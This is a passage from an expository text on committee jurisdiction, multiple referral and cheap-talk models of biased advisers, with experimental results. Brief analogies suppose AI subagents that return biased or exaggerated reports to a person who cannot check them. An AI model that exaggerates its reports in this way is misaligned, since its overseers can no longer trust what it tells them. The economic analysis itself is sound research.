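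An incumbent committee first proposes its bill. A member of another committee, the challenger, may then write a competing one. With probability p, the Parliamentarian sends the competing bill to the challenger's committee, which gains some jurisdiction even if the bill never passes. Otherwise the competing bill goes to the incumbent committee and dies there. The incumbent can prevent the challenge by moving its own bill toward what the challenger wants until a competing bill is no longer worth the effort.

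Under a closed rule with the status quo at 80, the committee at 20 gets 20 if it has no rival. Now add a rival committee at 50, for which writing a bill costs as much as moving policy 12 points away from its ideal. If it wins the referral, it gains jurisdiction worth 10 points and policy settles at 50. When the incumbent's bill is g points away from 50, the rival can expect to gain

p(g + 10) − 12

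by challenging. To keep the rival out, the incumbent has to choose a g no larger than 12/p − 10.

| Chance that the rival wins the referral | Bill the committee at 20 proposes | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 900 |
| 30% | 20 | 900 |
| 40% | 30 | 400 |
| 60% | 40 | 100 |
| 80% | 45 | 25 |

Up to 30 percent, the committee can ignore its rival. Beyond that, it concedes more and more on policy to protect its jurisdiction, and the principal benefits even though she has seen only one bill.

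She benefits because the rival in this example shares her ideal point. The incumbent moves its bill toward the rival, whether or not that brings it closer to the floor. A rival at 0 would make the bill worse for her, and a rival at 75 that badly wanted the subject could move it past 50. De Figueiredo's claim that contests over jurisdiction generally moderate policy therefore depends on who the likely challengers are.

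He tested the model on two bills about databases in the Congress of 1999–2000. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Feist* (1991) that copyright does not protect facts. Database owners, including eBay, wanted more protection. Bidder's Edge, a competitor, copied about 80,000 of eBay's pages a day. In January 1999 Howard Coble, who chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property, introduced H.R. 353. It would have let a database owner sue anyone who extracted a substantial part of a collection and harmed the owner's market, possibly for triple damages.

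Internet companies, universities and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed Coble's bill. In May they persuaded Thomas Bliley, chairman of the Commerce Committee, to introduce H.R. 1858, which offered much weaker protection. H.R. 1858 went to Bliley's committee because it gave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, which that committee oversees. Coble's bill would have amended the Sherman Antitrust Act, which is under the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction. A lobbyist who helped write Coble's bill told de Figueiredo that this choice was deliberate.

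According to the model, Coble could risk a strong bill only if a challenge seemed unlikely. De Figueiredo used committee hearings on copyright bills between 1946 and 1994 to estimate the chance of one. Judiciary held about 86 percent of those hearings. He excluded the Science Committee, because its chairman was in line to lead Judiciary and did not want to offend it, and put the chance at about 9 percent, adding that the true figure was probably lower. The lobbyist said that he and Coble's staff had discussed the possibility of a competing bill and dismissed it.

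This is consistent with the model, but it is weak evidence, as de Figueiredo acknowledges. The model predicts that a committee will moderate its bill when a challenge is likely. Here, a committee that expected no challenge did not moderate, but a committee that never considered rivals would have done the same. A stronger test would compare many subjects with different chances of a challenge and check whether committees wrote more moderate bills where a challenge was more likely.

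De Figueiredo also examined which members cosponsored each bill. Judiciary members were about 34 percentage points more likely than other members to cosponsor Coble's bill. Commerce members were about 23 points more likely to cosponsor Bliley's and 10 points less likely to cosponsor Coble's. Members whose districts had many jobs in education, a sign of a large university, tended not to cosponsor Coble's bill, but they were no more likely than others to cosponsor Bliley's.

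He takes this as a sign that Bliley's supporters were pursuing jurisdiction rather than their constituents' interests. But Bliley's bill had only 18 cosponsors, so he could easily have missed a real link with universities. The committee results are clearer, although members may have joined committees whose views they already shared.

The House leadership blocked both bills in the Rules Committee. De Figueiredo thinks the median member would probably have preferred either bill to the existing law. He suggests both sides refused to compromise because they expected to do better in the next Congress. Although a second committee had ended Judiciary's monopoly, the existing law stayed in place, as it would have under a rule requiring both committees to approve a bill.

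### Delay, turf disputes and duplicated programmes

Referring a bill to a second committee takes extra time, most obviously under sequential referral, where the second committee starts only after the first has finished. The Speaker's deadlines limit the delay, but a short deadline may defeat the purpose of the referral, since a committee with a week to examine a long bill will probably find little.

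Committees can also fight over the subjects they share. Oleszek describes how members draft bills to steer them toward a friendly committee and away from a hostile one. For example, they can write a telecommunications bill to amend either antitrust law, which belongs to Judiciary, or the Telecommunications Act, which belongs to Energy and Commerce. According to King, some committees employ staff known as "border cops" to guard their territory and look for new subjects to claim. But Oleszek says that cooperation is the norm, and that competition can improve policy if it isn't taken to extremes, because each committee contributes its own expertise.

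Committees can settle these disputes by giving up their review of a bill or by agreeing in advance on who handles what. In 2007, several committees received a bill on Iran that the Foreign Affairs Committee had reported. The Financial Services Committee agreed to give up its review so that the bill could reach the floor sooner, on the understanding that this would not weaken its claim to similar bills. The same year, the committees responsible for homeland security and transportation signed a memorandum dividing responsibility for emergency management.

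These arrangements save time by reducing overlap. If the committee at 75 waives its review, the bill that reaches the floor is the work of the committee at 20 alone, even though the record shows a referral to both. A memorandum can likewise split a shared subject into two parts, each controlled by one committee. The principal loses little from these arrangements when the second committee had only a marginal interest, but loses a good deal when it was the only one likely to object.

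Duplicated programmes are a more lasting drawback. Doran cites a 2011 count by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality, 80 for economic development and 47 for employment and training. He traces much of this duplication to overlapping jurisdictions. The House's education committee can create a college scholarship that the Department of Education runs, while Ways and Means creates a tax credit for the same expenses. The Agriculture Committee can fund scholarships in farming, and the Science Committee can do so in engineering. Each committee gets a programme to oversee and something to offer voters, and none has much reason to coordinate with the others. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* (2014) similarly finds that the first twenty years of multiple referral broadened committees'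 jurisdictions and fragmented responsibility for programmes.

The line from 0 to 100 leaves this problem out, because the floor can choose only one point on it. In practice, Congress can settle a disagreement between two committees by giving each its own programme.

Some legal scholars defend duplication by arguing that it makes failure less likely, just as an aircraft with two engines can keep flying on one. If each of two antipoverty programmes misses 10 percent of the people who need it, and the misses are independent, only 1 percent get nothing. But the misses may not be independent, because someone who struggles with government forms could easily go without both food stamps and a tax credit.

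Doran himself sees a different benefit in overlapping committees, that they encourage legislators to specialise and give Congress better information. The reform he finds most promising would keep the overlap but reduce the committees' procedural privileges, such as protecting their bills from amendment on the floor. Several committees could then design competing programmes, and Congress would be freer to combine them or adopt only one.

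## Equal reporting rights: who may put a proposal before the principal

A legislature that refers a matter to two committees must also decide what each may put before the floor. It can let both bring a bill, or let one bring a bill and the other only comment on it. The choice matters most when the floor, as the principal, can't amend the bills, because it can then only pick from what the committees offer.

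### Competing proposals

Suppose again that the status quo is at 70. Everyone knows everyone else's preferred outcome. If only the committee at 20 may propose and the principal can't amend, it gets 30, the lowest outcome she will accept. If the committee at 75 may propose as well, the principal picks whichever of the two proposals and the status quo is closest to 50.

If the committee at 20 proposes 30 as before, the committee at 75 can beat it with 69, which is 19 points from 50 instead of 20. The committee at 20 could then beat 69 with 32, the committee at 75 could beat 32 with 67, and so on. Only 50 can't be beaten, because if the winning proposal is on one side of 50, the committee on the other side can propose one that both it and the principal prefer. So both committees propose 50, and the principal's loss falls from 400 to 0.

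With committees at 20 and 35, the contest stops at 35. The committee at 35 proposes its own ideal point. To beat that, the committee at 20 would have to offer something between 35 and 65, and it likes all of those outcomes less than 35. The principal would prefer 50, but neither committee has a reason to propose it. (In theory both could propose 40, since neither could then improve the result alone. But both would rather have 35, so it is hard to see why they would end up there.)

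The table gives the outcome for three status quos, with the principal's loss in brackets.

| Status quo | 20 alone | 20 and 35 | 20 and 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 (100) | 40 (100) | 50 (0) |
| 70 | 30 (400) | 35 (225) | 50 (0) |
| 80 | 20 (900) | 35 (225) | 50 (0) |

A rival on the same side of the principal limits the damage when the status quo is bad. It makes no difference when the status quo is at 60, because the committee at 20 already has to accept 40. A rival on the other side brings the outcome to 50 in every row, and it need not be far away, since a committee at 55 would work as well as the one at 75.

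If the committee at 75 may comment but not propose, the outcome goes back to 30. The committee can point out that 30 is a poor bill, but the principal already knows that, and her only alternative is a status quo just as far from 50. When everyone knows the facts, a right to comment has no effect without a right to propose.

The contest also depends on the principal being able to tell which of two bills is closer to what she wants. If only the committees know what a bill would do, each can claim that its own bill is the moderate one.

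### The open, modified and closed rules

Gilligan and Krehbiel took up this problem in 1989, two years after their model of a single expert committee. As in the cheap-talk model, the strictness the principal needs, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, but two parties know it exactly. In the 1989 model they are members of one committee, but they could just as well be two committees. The strict party would like the rules set b points above θ, and the lenient one would like them b points below. The principal knows both biases.

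Gilligan and Krehbiel compared three rules:

- Under the open rule, each committee recommends a level of strictness, and the principal may choose any level she likes.
- Under the modified rule, each committee puts forward a bill, and she chooses between the two bills and the status quo.
- Under the closed rule, one committee puts forward a bill and the other may only give a speech. She chooses between the bill and the status quo.

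The open and modified rules give the committees equal reporting rights. The closed rule does not.

The outcome under the open rule depends on how the principal reacts when the two reports differ. Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that she then ignores both and sets the rules at 50, her best guess without advice. Suppose b is 10 and θ is 80, so the strict committee wants 90 and the lenient one wants 70. If both report 80, she chooses 80, which is 10 points from each committee's ideal. If either reports something else, she chooses 50, which is 20 points from the lenient committee's ideal and 40 from the strict one's, so both tell the truth.

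Now suppose that θ is 60. The lenient committee wants 50, and it can get that by contradicting the other committee. The committees no longer agree honestly when θ is between 30 and 70, or in general within 2b of the middle. The principal sets the rules at 50 in that range and gets exactly what she wants outside it. On a scale from 0 to 1, θ falls in the range with probability 4b, and her average squared miss there is (2b)²/3. Her expected loss is 4b × 4b²/3, or 16b³/3.

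If the strict committee proposes under the closed rule and the status quo is 50, then for most values of θ it proposes its own ideal, θ + 10, and gets it. When θ is 20, for example, it proposes 30. The lenient committee wants 10, but if it objects, the principal will keep the status quo of 50, which is worse for the committee than 30.

An objection becomes a real threat when θ is somewhat above 50. If θ is 65, the strict committee wants 75 and the lenient one wants 55. The lenient committee prefers the status quo to any bill above 60, so the strict committee proposes 60 as a compromise. When θ is between 40 and 60, the status quo survives.

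Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, give the principal's expected payoffs in these equilibria on the scale from 0 to 1:

Open rule: −16b³/3

Closed rule: −16b³/3 − b²(1 − 8b)

They divide her loss into two parts, much like the b² + σ² of a single delegate. Lost information is the variance of the gap between the outcome and her ideal, and the shifted average is the square of the average gap. The table converts both to the scale from 0 to 100.

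| Bias | Rule | Lost information | Shifted average | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Open | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| 10 | Closed | 37 | 36 | 73 |
| 20 | Open | 427 | 0 | 427 |
| 20 | Closed | 171 | 16 | 187 |

At both biases, either rule improves on the single adviser of the cheap-talk model.

At a bias of 10, unequal rights hurt the principal. She learns slightly more than under the open rule, but the resulting rules are 6 points too strict on average, which outweighs the gain. At a bias of 20, she is better off under the closed rule, even though it favours one committee, because under the open rule she learns nothing across 80 of the 100 points. The open and closed rules are equally good for her at a bias of 12.5, where the term b²(1 − 8b) is zero.

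The shift toward the proposing committee is smaller at a bias of 20 (4 points) than at a bias of 10 (6 points), because a more extreme proposer has to compromise or accept the status quo more often. These figures come from Battaglini and colleagues, who nonetheless say the shift grows with the bias. The equilibrium they describe implies that it grows only up to a bias of 12.5.

The rule also matters to the committees. At a bias of 10, the strict committee's expected loss falls from 153 under the open rule to 53 when it alone may propose, while the lenient committee's rises from 153 to 293, so they have a reason to fight over who gets to write the bill. At a bias of 20, even the committee that may speak but not propose does better under the closed rule, with a loss of 747 instead of 827. The proposer's advantage hurts it, but the benefit of a better-informed principal outweighs that harm.

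Another weakness of the closed rule is that the principal must commit to keeping it, which an open rule does not require. When the strict committee proposes 30, the principal can work out that θ is 20, and she would then like to amend the bill to 20. If the committee expects her to do that, it has no reason to propose 30. Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu point out that the informational argument for the closed rule does not explain how a legislature commits itself to keeping the rule afterwards.

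### What to believe when reports conflict

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, reached a very different conclusion from the same model. They found an equilibrium under the open rule in which both committees always tell the truth, so the principal's loss is zero at a bias of 10 or 20. She can also learn everything under the modified rule, but never under the closed rule, where even in the best equilibrium her loss is 13 at a bias of 10 and 107 at a bias of 20.

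The disagreement comes from what the principal believes when the reports conflict. If both committees always tell the truth, the reports never differ. She can't use the ordinary rules of probability to draw a conclusion from an event she thought impossible, so the modeler has to choose what she believes. Gilligan and Krehbiel had her fall back on 50 whatever the reports were. Krishna and Morgan let her response depend on both reports and chose it so that neither committee could gain by lying.

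An example shows what this requires. Suppose that the bias is 10, the strict committee reports 65 and the lenient one reports 60. Only one of them needs to have lied, but the principal can't tell which:

- If the truth is 60, the strict committee has exaggerated. It wants 70, so any choice between 60 and 80 would reward it.
- If the truth is 65, the lenient committee has understated. It wants 55, so any choice between 45 and 65 would reward it.

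To deter both lies, she has to set the rules at 45 or below, or at 80 or above. So when the two reports are only 5 points apart, she must choose a policy at least 15 points from both. She would do this willingly only if she believed that θ was, say, 45. But that would mean both committees had overstated θ, including the lenient one, which wants looser rules.

Reports that are far apart are easier to handle. If the committees report 40 and 90, any choice from 60 to 70 deters both of them, and a sensible person might well choose one of those anyway. The construction fails at biases above 25, because two similar reports near the middle could then rule out every policy from 0 to 100.

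Krehbiel replied in 2001 that signalling is somewhat hazy in all of these models, but distinctly less plausible in Krishna and Morgan's main result. The example suggests one reason to agree with him. But the older assumption is also crude, because a principal who hears 78 from one committee and 82 from the other would hardly set the rules at 50.

Krehbiel also appealed to evidence from Congress, where bills from committees whose members disagree tend to get restrictive rules. If opposed members could tell the floor everything under an open rule, the floor would have the least reason to restrict amendments to their bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria fit this pattern better, since in them the closed rule is better when opposed members have large biases. The evidence is indirect, though, because party leaders may restrict amendments to a bill because it is contentious, and contentious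 bills are likely to divide committees.

### Choosing between two finished proposals

Both models assume that the committees know θ exactly. *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, by Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, drops this assumption in a model close to the modified rule. Two experts each have a noisy estimate of the right policy, and each makes a binding proposal. The principal has to choose one of the two because she lacks the knowledge to change them, and unlike in the modified rule, she can't keep the status quo. A person who can't read code is in a similar position when two AI subagents each return a finished change.

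Competition may lead experts to exaggerate beyond their biases, rather than pull their proposals toward the centre as it did for the committees at 20 and 75. Suppose that both experts want a policy 10 points above the principal's ideal, and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15. The principal knows that both experts inflate their proposals, so she takes the lower one. An expert's proposal therefore matters only if the other one is higher, in which case the other expert's estimate was probably higher too. This suggests that his own estimate was too low, so he adds about 8.5 points to the 10 he already wanted to add.

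Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The exaggeration does the principal no harm in this example. Taking the lower of two proposals offsets it by lowering the result about 8.5 points on average, so the policy still ends up an average of 10 points too high, as it would with one expert. But the variance of the errors falls from 225 to about 153. Her expected loss is about 253, compared with 325 if she leaves the task to one expert.

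In the same model, the principal gains from a biased second expert even if she already has an unbiased one. She also does better with two experts who share the same bias than with two whose biases are exactly opposite. When the biases are opposite, the average policy is closer to her ideal, but the lower proposal nearly always comes from the same expert, so she makes little use of what the other knows. The example with committees at 20 and 75 led to the opposite conclusion because those committees knew all the facts, so there were no errors to reduce.

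A small bonus for the expert whose proposal the principal chooses brings the proposals closer to honest estimates. Beyond a certain point, a larger bonus makes her worse off, because the experts add so little to their estimates that the lower of the two proposals tends to fall below her ideal. These results cover only equilibria in which each expert adds the same amount whatever his estimate is.

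### Testing the rules in a laboratory

Theory alone can't settle which equilibrium people would reach, and legislative records seldom show what a committee privately knew. Battaglini and colleagues therefore tested the open and closed rules on students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They left out the modified rule, so the experiment compares equal and unequal rights but does not test competing proposals.

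The main treatments had 320 participants. At the start of each session, the computer assigned every player a fixed role as a principal or an adviser, which corresponds to a reviewer. In each of 30 rounds, it formed new groups and drew a number θ from 0 to 100, which only the advisers saw. Each adviser also saw the outcome that would pay them best, which was 10 or 20 points from θ depending on the treatment. In groups with two advisers, one wanted a higher outcome than the principal did and the other wanted a lower one. The two advisers sent their reports at the same time, and the principal then chose an outcome.

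The three arrangements were one adviser under the open rule, two advisers under the open rule, and two advisers under the closed rule with a status quo of 50. The table compares the principals' average losses with the predictions. For one adviser, both prediction columns give the loss from the cheap-talk model.

| Bias | Arrangement | Gilligan and Krehbiel's prediction | Krishna and Morgan's prediction | Observed loss |
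|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One adviser, open rule | 308 | 308 | 134 |
| 10 | Two advisers, open rule | 53 | 0 | 94 |
| 10 | Two advisers, closed rule | 73 | 13 | 131 |
| 20 | One adviser, open rule | 608 | 608 | 383 |
| 20 | Two advisers, open rule | 427 | 0 | 307 |
| 20 | Two advisers, closed rule | 187 | 107 | 368 |

The principals fell far short of learning everything. With two advisers under the open rule, their choices rose by about 0.85 points for each point of θ when the bias was 10, but by only 0.60 when it was 20, compared with 1 under full revelation. With two advisers, losses increased with the bias under both rules, and the increase was statistically significant. This supports Gilligan and Krehbiel's account over Krishna and Morgan's, though the size of the losses matches neither very well.

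The principals' responses also did not deter lying in the way Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium requires. They met the equilibrium's conditions for only about half of the values of θ, mostly those nearer to 50.

#### Did the second adviser help?

Average losses under the open rule were 40 points lower with two advisers than with one at the low bias, and 76 points lower at the high bias. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Battaglini and colleagues conclude that a second adviser does not significantly improve the principal's payoff.

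The test had little power to detect an improvement. People in the same session play with one another repeatedly, so their results are not independent. Battaglini and colleagues therefore treated each session as a single observation (or, in the one-adviser treatments, each separate group of players within two sessions), which left four observations per treatment. There are only 70 ways to divide eight ranked results into two sets of four, so even if every session with two advisers beat every group with one, the one-sided p-value would be 1/70, or about 0.014. One bad session could make the result insignificant.

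At the high bias, three of the four two-adviser sessions had losses between 252 and 294, lower than any of the one-adviser groups, whose losses ranged from 326 to 526. The fourth had a loss of 398, and the p-value rose to 0.10. The result leaves the value of a second adviser uncertain and should not count as evidence that the second adviser was useless.

Another set of treatments kept the same players together for all 30 rounds. At the low bias, the average loss was 111 with one adviser and 46 with two, a significant difference. At the high bias, it was 501 with one adviser and 285 with two, but this difference was not significant. These estimates are rough because the two-adviser treatments had only six groups each. Still, two advisers did better than one in all four comparisons under the open rule.

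The improvement was still much smaller than the theory predicts. At the low bias, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium predicts that a second adviser will cut the loss by about 255 points, but the observed cut was 40. Much of the shortfall arose because principals with one adviser lost only 134 points, compared with a predicted 308, which left less room for a second adviser to help. Other experiments with a single adviser have also found that people communicate more than the most informative equilibrium predicts.

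#### Exaggeration and the confusion effect

When two advisers reported under the open rule, both exaggerated. In more than 95 percent of cases, one report was above the truth and the other below it. At the low bias, the advisers' ideal outcomes were at most 20 points apart, but their reports were 48 points apart on average. At the high bias, their ideal outcomes were at most 40 points apart, and their reports were 75 points apart on average. Many advisers reported 0 or 100.

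A principal can cancel out much of this by averaging the two reports, and principals' choices broadly followed the average. If θ is 60 and the advisers report 85 and 35, the average is 60. But if they report 100 and 0, the average is 50 whatever θ is. At the high bias, some advisers reported 0 with θ as high as 70, and some reported 100 with θ as low as 20. The principal could therefore infer little more from this pair of reports than that θ was somewhere in a wide middle range.

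Battaglini and colleagues explain the small gain from the second adviser partly by what they call the confusion effect. A principal tends to follow a single recommendation but, they argue, tends to ignore two conflicting ones and choose 50. Principals did choose 50 more often with two advisers than with one, though the difference was significant only at the high bias.

The effect may be smaller than this description suggests. With two advisers, principals chose a number within half a point of 50 in 4 percent of cases at the low bias and about 11 percent at the high bias. The reports almost always conflicted, so most principals must have used conflicting reports rather than ignored them. Some choices of 50 may not reflect confusion, because 50 is a reasonable answer to reports of 0 and 100. The experiment can't show whether a principal who chose 50 gave up or made the best of two uninformative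 reports.

#### When only one adviser may propose

Under the closed rule, advisers mostly used the right to propose to serve their own interests. At the low bias level, 70 percent of their proposals were at or very near their own ideal, and only about 3 percent were near the principal's. At the high bias level, 53 percent were near their own ideal.

Principals accepted almost every proposal below 50 but rejected more than half of those just above it. They were right to be suspicious of these higher proposals, because a proposal of 60 from an adviser with a bias of 10 suggests that θ is about 50, so the status quo is already where the principal wants it.

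The closed rule shifted the outcome significantly toward the proposing adviser, by about 6.5 points at both biases. Under the open rule, the shift was 1 point at the low bias and less than 3 at the high bias. In return, the closed rule should have lost less information, but the losses from missing information did not differ significantly. They were 87 under the closed rule and 93 under the open rule at the low bias, and 326 and 301 at the high bias.

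Principals did better under the open rule at both biases, though the evidence is marginal at the low bias (p = 0.057) and weaker at the high bias (p = 0.17). In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria, unequal rights have their clearest advantage at the high bias, where the predicted loss is 187 under the closed rule and 427 under the open rule. The observed losses were 368 under the closed rule and 307 under the open rule.

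The form of the second adviser's message also seems to matter. In the main treatments, that adviser could report only a single number. In a separate treatment, the adviser could name a range, as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's original model, and the loss under the closed rule fell to 75 at the low bias. That was significantly lower than with one adviser. Compared with the open rule, the loss was lower but not significantly so (75 against 94), while the information loss was significantly smaller. At the high bias, the loss was still 351. So with moderate biases, an adviser with no right to propose can still be useful if it has a good way to express what it knows.

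#### Other experiments with two advisers

Experiments with other designs also find less communication than the most optimistic models allow. In theory, two advisers can generally reveal everything when the decision has several dimensions, but Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, found that partial communication was the norm. Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, had advisers report one after the other and found that principals did no better with two advisers than with one, whether or not the advisers' biases were aligned. The principals recognised that advisers exaggerated and corrected for it, extracting the same amount of information in every condition, which was more than theory predicted.

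That correction is easier when the principal knows which way each adviser leans and by how much, as the players in Hong Kong did. In an earlier experiment, *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) told each adviser their own preferences but hid them from the principal. The advisers exaggerated more as the rounds went on, and communication broke down. Someone who asks two AI subagents the same question may be closer to this second situation, since she rarely knows their biases.

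## Reviewers whose biases lie on different sides of the principal

A principal who knows which way her possible reviewers lean can choose which ones to combine. The committees at 20 and 75 have *opposed biases*, because one wants less than she does and the other wants more. The committees at 20 and 35 have *like biases*. Opposed biases are better for her when everyone knows the facts, since competition between the two committees then brings the outcome to 50. When only the committees know the facts, which pairing is better also depends on whether they report in turn, how good their evidence is, and how many questions the decision involves.

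### One reviewer after another

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know θ exactly and report in turn. The second expert hears the first one's report, and the principal hears both before she sets the policy. Whatever the experts' biases, she cannot always learn θ.

When both experts are biased in the same direction, the second doesn't help the principal. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, both experts want stricter rules than she does, one by 2.5 points and the other by about 11. Her expected loss is 83 if she asks only the less biased expert, 332 if she asks only the more biased one, and 251 if she asks both, in the equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan describe. Other equilibria with both experts are better, but none brings her loss below 83. Even the more biased expert would prefer that she ask only the less biased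 one, because vague information hurts everyone.

With opposed biases, she always gains unless the experts are too extreme. The committees at 20 and 75 each reveal nothing alone, which leaves her with a loss of 833. Suppose that the lenient committee, which wants the rules set at θ − 30, reports first, and the strict one, which wants θ + 25, reports last. The model then has an equilibrium that works like this:

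- If θ is 50 or less, the lenient committee reports it exactly. Otherwise it reports only "above 50", and the principal sets the rules at 75.
- The strict committee may accept an exact figure or replace it with one at least 50 points higher. The principal follows whichever figure results.

When θ is 40, the lenient committee would like 10. If it reports 30, the strict committee, which wants 65, will replace that with 80. The lenient committee is better off reporting 40, which the strict committee accepts because the lowest replacement, 90, is just as far from 65. The principal learns θ exactly half the time, and her loss falls to 104. If the strict committee reports first, she learns θ only when it is above 60, and her loss is 180.

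The gap of 50 points is twice the strict committee's bias. If that bias were 50, a replacement would have to be 100 points higher, which the scale does not allow. Krishna and Morgan find more generally that consulting two extremists has no value, and that adding an extremist who reports last does not help either. *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version, adds that a longer debate that allows rebuttal can reveal all of the experts' information when their biases are opposed.

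The case against using experts with biases in the same direction depends on the experts reporting one after the other. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that if two experts who both want stricter rules report at the same time, the principal can follow the less strict recommendation. Neither expert can then gain by exaggerating alone, so both may as well tell the truth. But they lose nothing by agreeing to exaggerate together, and the arrangement also fails if there is a small chance that an expert has misread the facts.

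Battaglini finds the same weakness with opposed biases. On a scale of 100 points, simultaneous reports can reveal everything only if the two biases add up to 50 or less, and those of the committees at 20 and 75 add up to 55. Even when the biases are small enough, reviewers no longer report truthfully in every case once there is a small chance of mistakes.

### When lying or reporting has a cost

In cheap talk, lying carries no direct penalty. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2021) instead studies two opposed reviewers who know the facts and face larger penalties for bigger lies, and a principal who chooses between two alternatives. The principal learns everything in some equilibria, but these require implausible beliefs. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, each reviewer sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, and the principal learns the facts for certain only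 when one alternative is much better than the other.

In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), reviewers can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Each reviewer has either its own separate evidence or none. If disclosure is free, each discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone. If disclosure is costly, adding a second reviewer makes the first disclose less. A reviewer that stays silent to avoid the cost leaves the principal with a worse opinion of its case than its evidence supports. But it expects the other reviewer's evidence to partly correct that opinion, so it gains less by disclosing.

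When disclosure is costly, the principal can be worse off with two reviewers than with one, even if their biases are opposed. A fall in the disclosure cost can also hurt her. If concealment is costly instead, for example because an auditor may discover it and fine the reviewer, adding a second reviewer makes the first disclose more and always benefits the principal.

### Reviewers who each have their own evidence

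Krishna and Morgan's experts know the same thing, so the second can help only by keeping the first honest. In *Interested Experts and Policy Advice*, Austen-Smith (1993) gives each of two committees its own imperfect evidence and compares what happens when a House refers to one committee, to both at once, or to one after the other. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) summarises the results as showing that the committees reveal more when they report in turn than when they report at the same time, and that it makes little difference whether their biases are alike or opposed.

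A small example suggests why the direction of bias matters so little in this kind of model. Suppose that the right strictness is either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and that each committee sees a "low" or "high" signal that is correct 70 percent of the time. The principal sets strictness at its expected value given the reports. If a lone committee sees a low signal, an honest report leads her to choose 30 and a false one leads her to choose 70. A committee that wants the rules 10 points too strict would prefer 40, which is closer to 30 than to 70, so it tells the truth. It would lie only if its bias were above 20. If a second committee also reports honestly, each report moves the policy by about 34 points instead of 40, and the limit falls to about 17, whichever way the second committee leans.

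The order can matter because a committee that reports second knows how much its report will change. Suppose now that the chance of needing strict rules is only 20 percent, and that the second committee has a low signal and a bias of 15 toward strictness:

- If the first committee has honestly reported "low", an honest second report leads to about 4 and a false one to 20. The second committee wants about 19, so it lies.
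- If the first committee has honestly reported "high", an honest second report leads to 20 and a false one to about 58. The second committee wants 35, so it tells the truth.

The principal can therefore rely on the second committee's report whenever the first one reports "high". If both report at once, the second committee doesn't know whether the first is reporting "high". On balance it prefers to claim a high signal, so its report is useless to the principal.

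When reviewers have separate evidence, the principal can learn from a second reviewer who is biased in the same direction as the first. This is consistent with Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb's model of noisy experts, in which two experts with the same bias served the principal better than two with opposing biases.

### Decisions with more than one dimension

When the House debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, it had to weigh health against jobs. Car makers and environmentalists knew more about the likely effects than the House did, but both were biased. Battaglini proves that a principal in this position can learn all the facts from two reviewers who both know them, however biased they are.

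In the simplest case, each reviewer agrees with the principal on one dimension. Suppose the car makers want the same air quality as the House but more protection for jobs, and the environmentalists want the same protection for jobs but cleaner air. The House believes the car makers about air and the environmentalists about jobs. Once the environmentalists' report settles the jobs question, the car makers can change only the air quality, where they want what the House wants, so they have no reason to lie. The environmentalists have no reason to lie either, because they can change only the protection for jobs, where they too agree with the House.

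(The actual debate seems to have gone the other way. In an account by Austen-Smith that Battaglini quotes, supporters of tighter rules presented evidence on health, and opponents argued almost exclusively from economics. Each group was talking about the subject on which it was presumably most biased.)

The method also works when a reviewer disagrees on both dimensions. Suppose that a reviewer's ideal point is 30 points from the principal's on the first dimension and 10 on the second. The principal lets this reviewer's report move the outcome only along a line through her own ideal point, at right angles to the direction of its bias. If the outcome is t points along that line, its squared distance from the reviewer's ideal is

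30² + 10² + t² = 1,000 + t²

This is smallest at the principal's ideal, where t is zero. The reviewer can only hurt itself by lying. The second reviewer gets a different line, and together the two lines cover every possible outcome.

This result holds whatever the size of the biases. Each reviewer reports one number, and the two numbers can never conflict, so the principal never has to guess who lied. For the same reason, the equilibrium survives a small chance of mistakes, unlike the equilibria on a single line. Battaglini uses the result to explain how a legislature can learn from preference outliers.

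The reviewers' biases can't lie along the same line, but they don't have to be opposed. Biases of (30, 10) and (30, 12) meet this condition, although both reviewers want more of everything than the principal does. The condition fails for biases of (30, 10) and (−30, −10) because both reviewers would get the same line.

The first of these pairs also shows how fragile the result can be. If both reviewers know the facts only approximately, the principal has to combine measurements along two lines about 3 degrees apart, which multiplies each reviewer's error by about 17. Even when the lines are at right angles, some of the reviewers' information goes unused. If each reviewer's estimate on each dimension has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, using one reviewer per dimension gives a loss of 100 + 100 = 200. Averaging both reviewers' estimates on each dimension would reduce the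 loss to 100, but it would let each reviewer influence the dimension on which it is biased. According to Valsecchi, a later paper by Battaglini (2004) found that noise of this kind makes full revelation impossible for any number of experts and dimensions.

Another objection is that Battaglini assumes θ can be any pair of numbers. Suppose instead that θ is the amounts of money two programmes need, and that everyone knows the total is at most 100. If one reviewer reports 70 for the first programme and the other reports 60 for the second, the principal knows that at least one report is false but not which. She has to choose what to believe, as she does when reports conflict on a single line.

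The laboratory evidence is also less encouraging than the theorem, since Vespa and Wilson found mostly partial communication.

### The convex hull of the reviewers' preferences

With more than two reviewers, it isn't obvious what "opposed" should mean. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for a person who consults several AI models, none of which shares her preferences. Her utility, which measures how good each result is for her, must be close to a weighted average of the models' utilities (that is, it must lie approximately in their *convex hull*).

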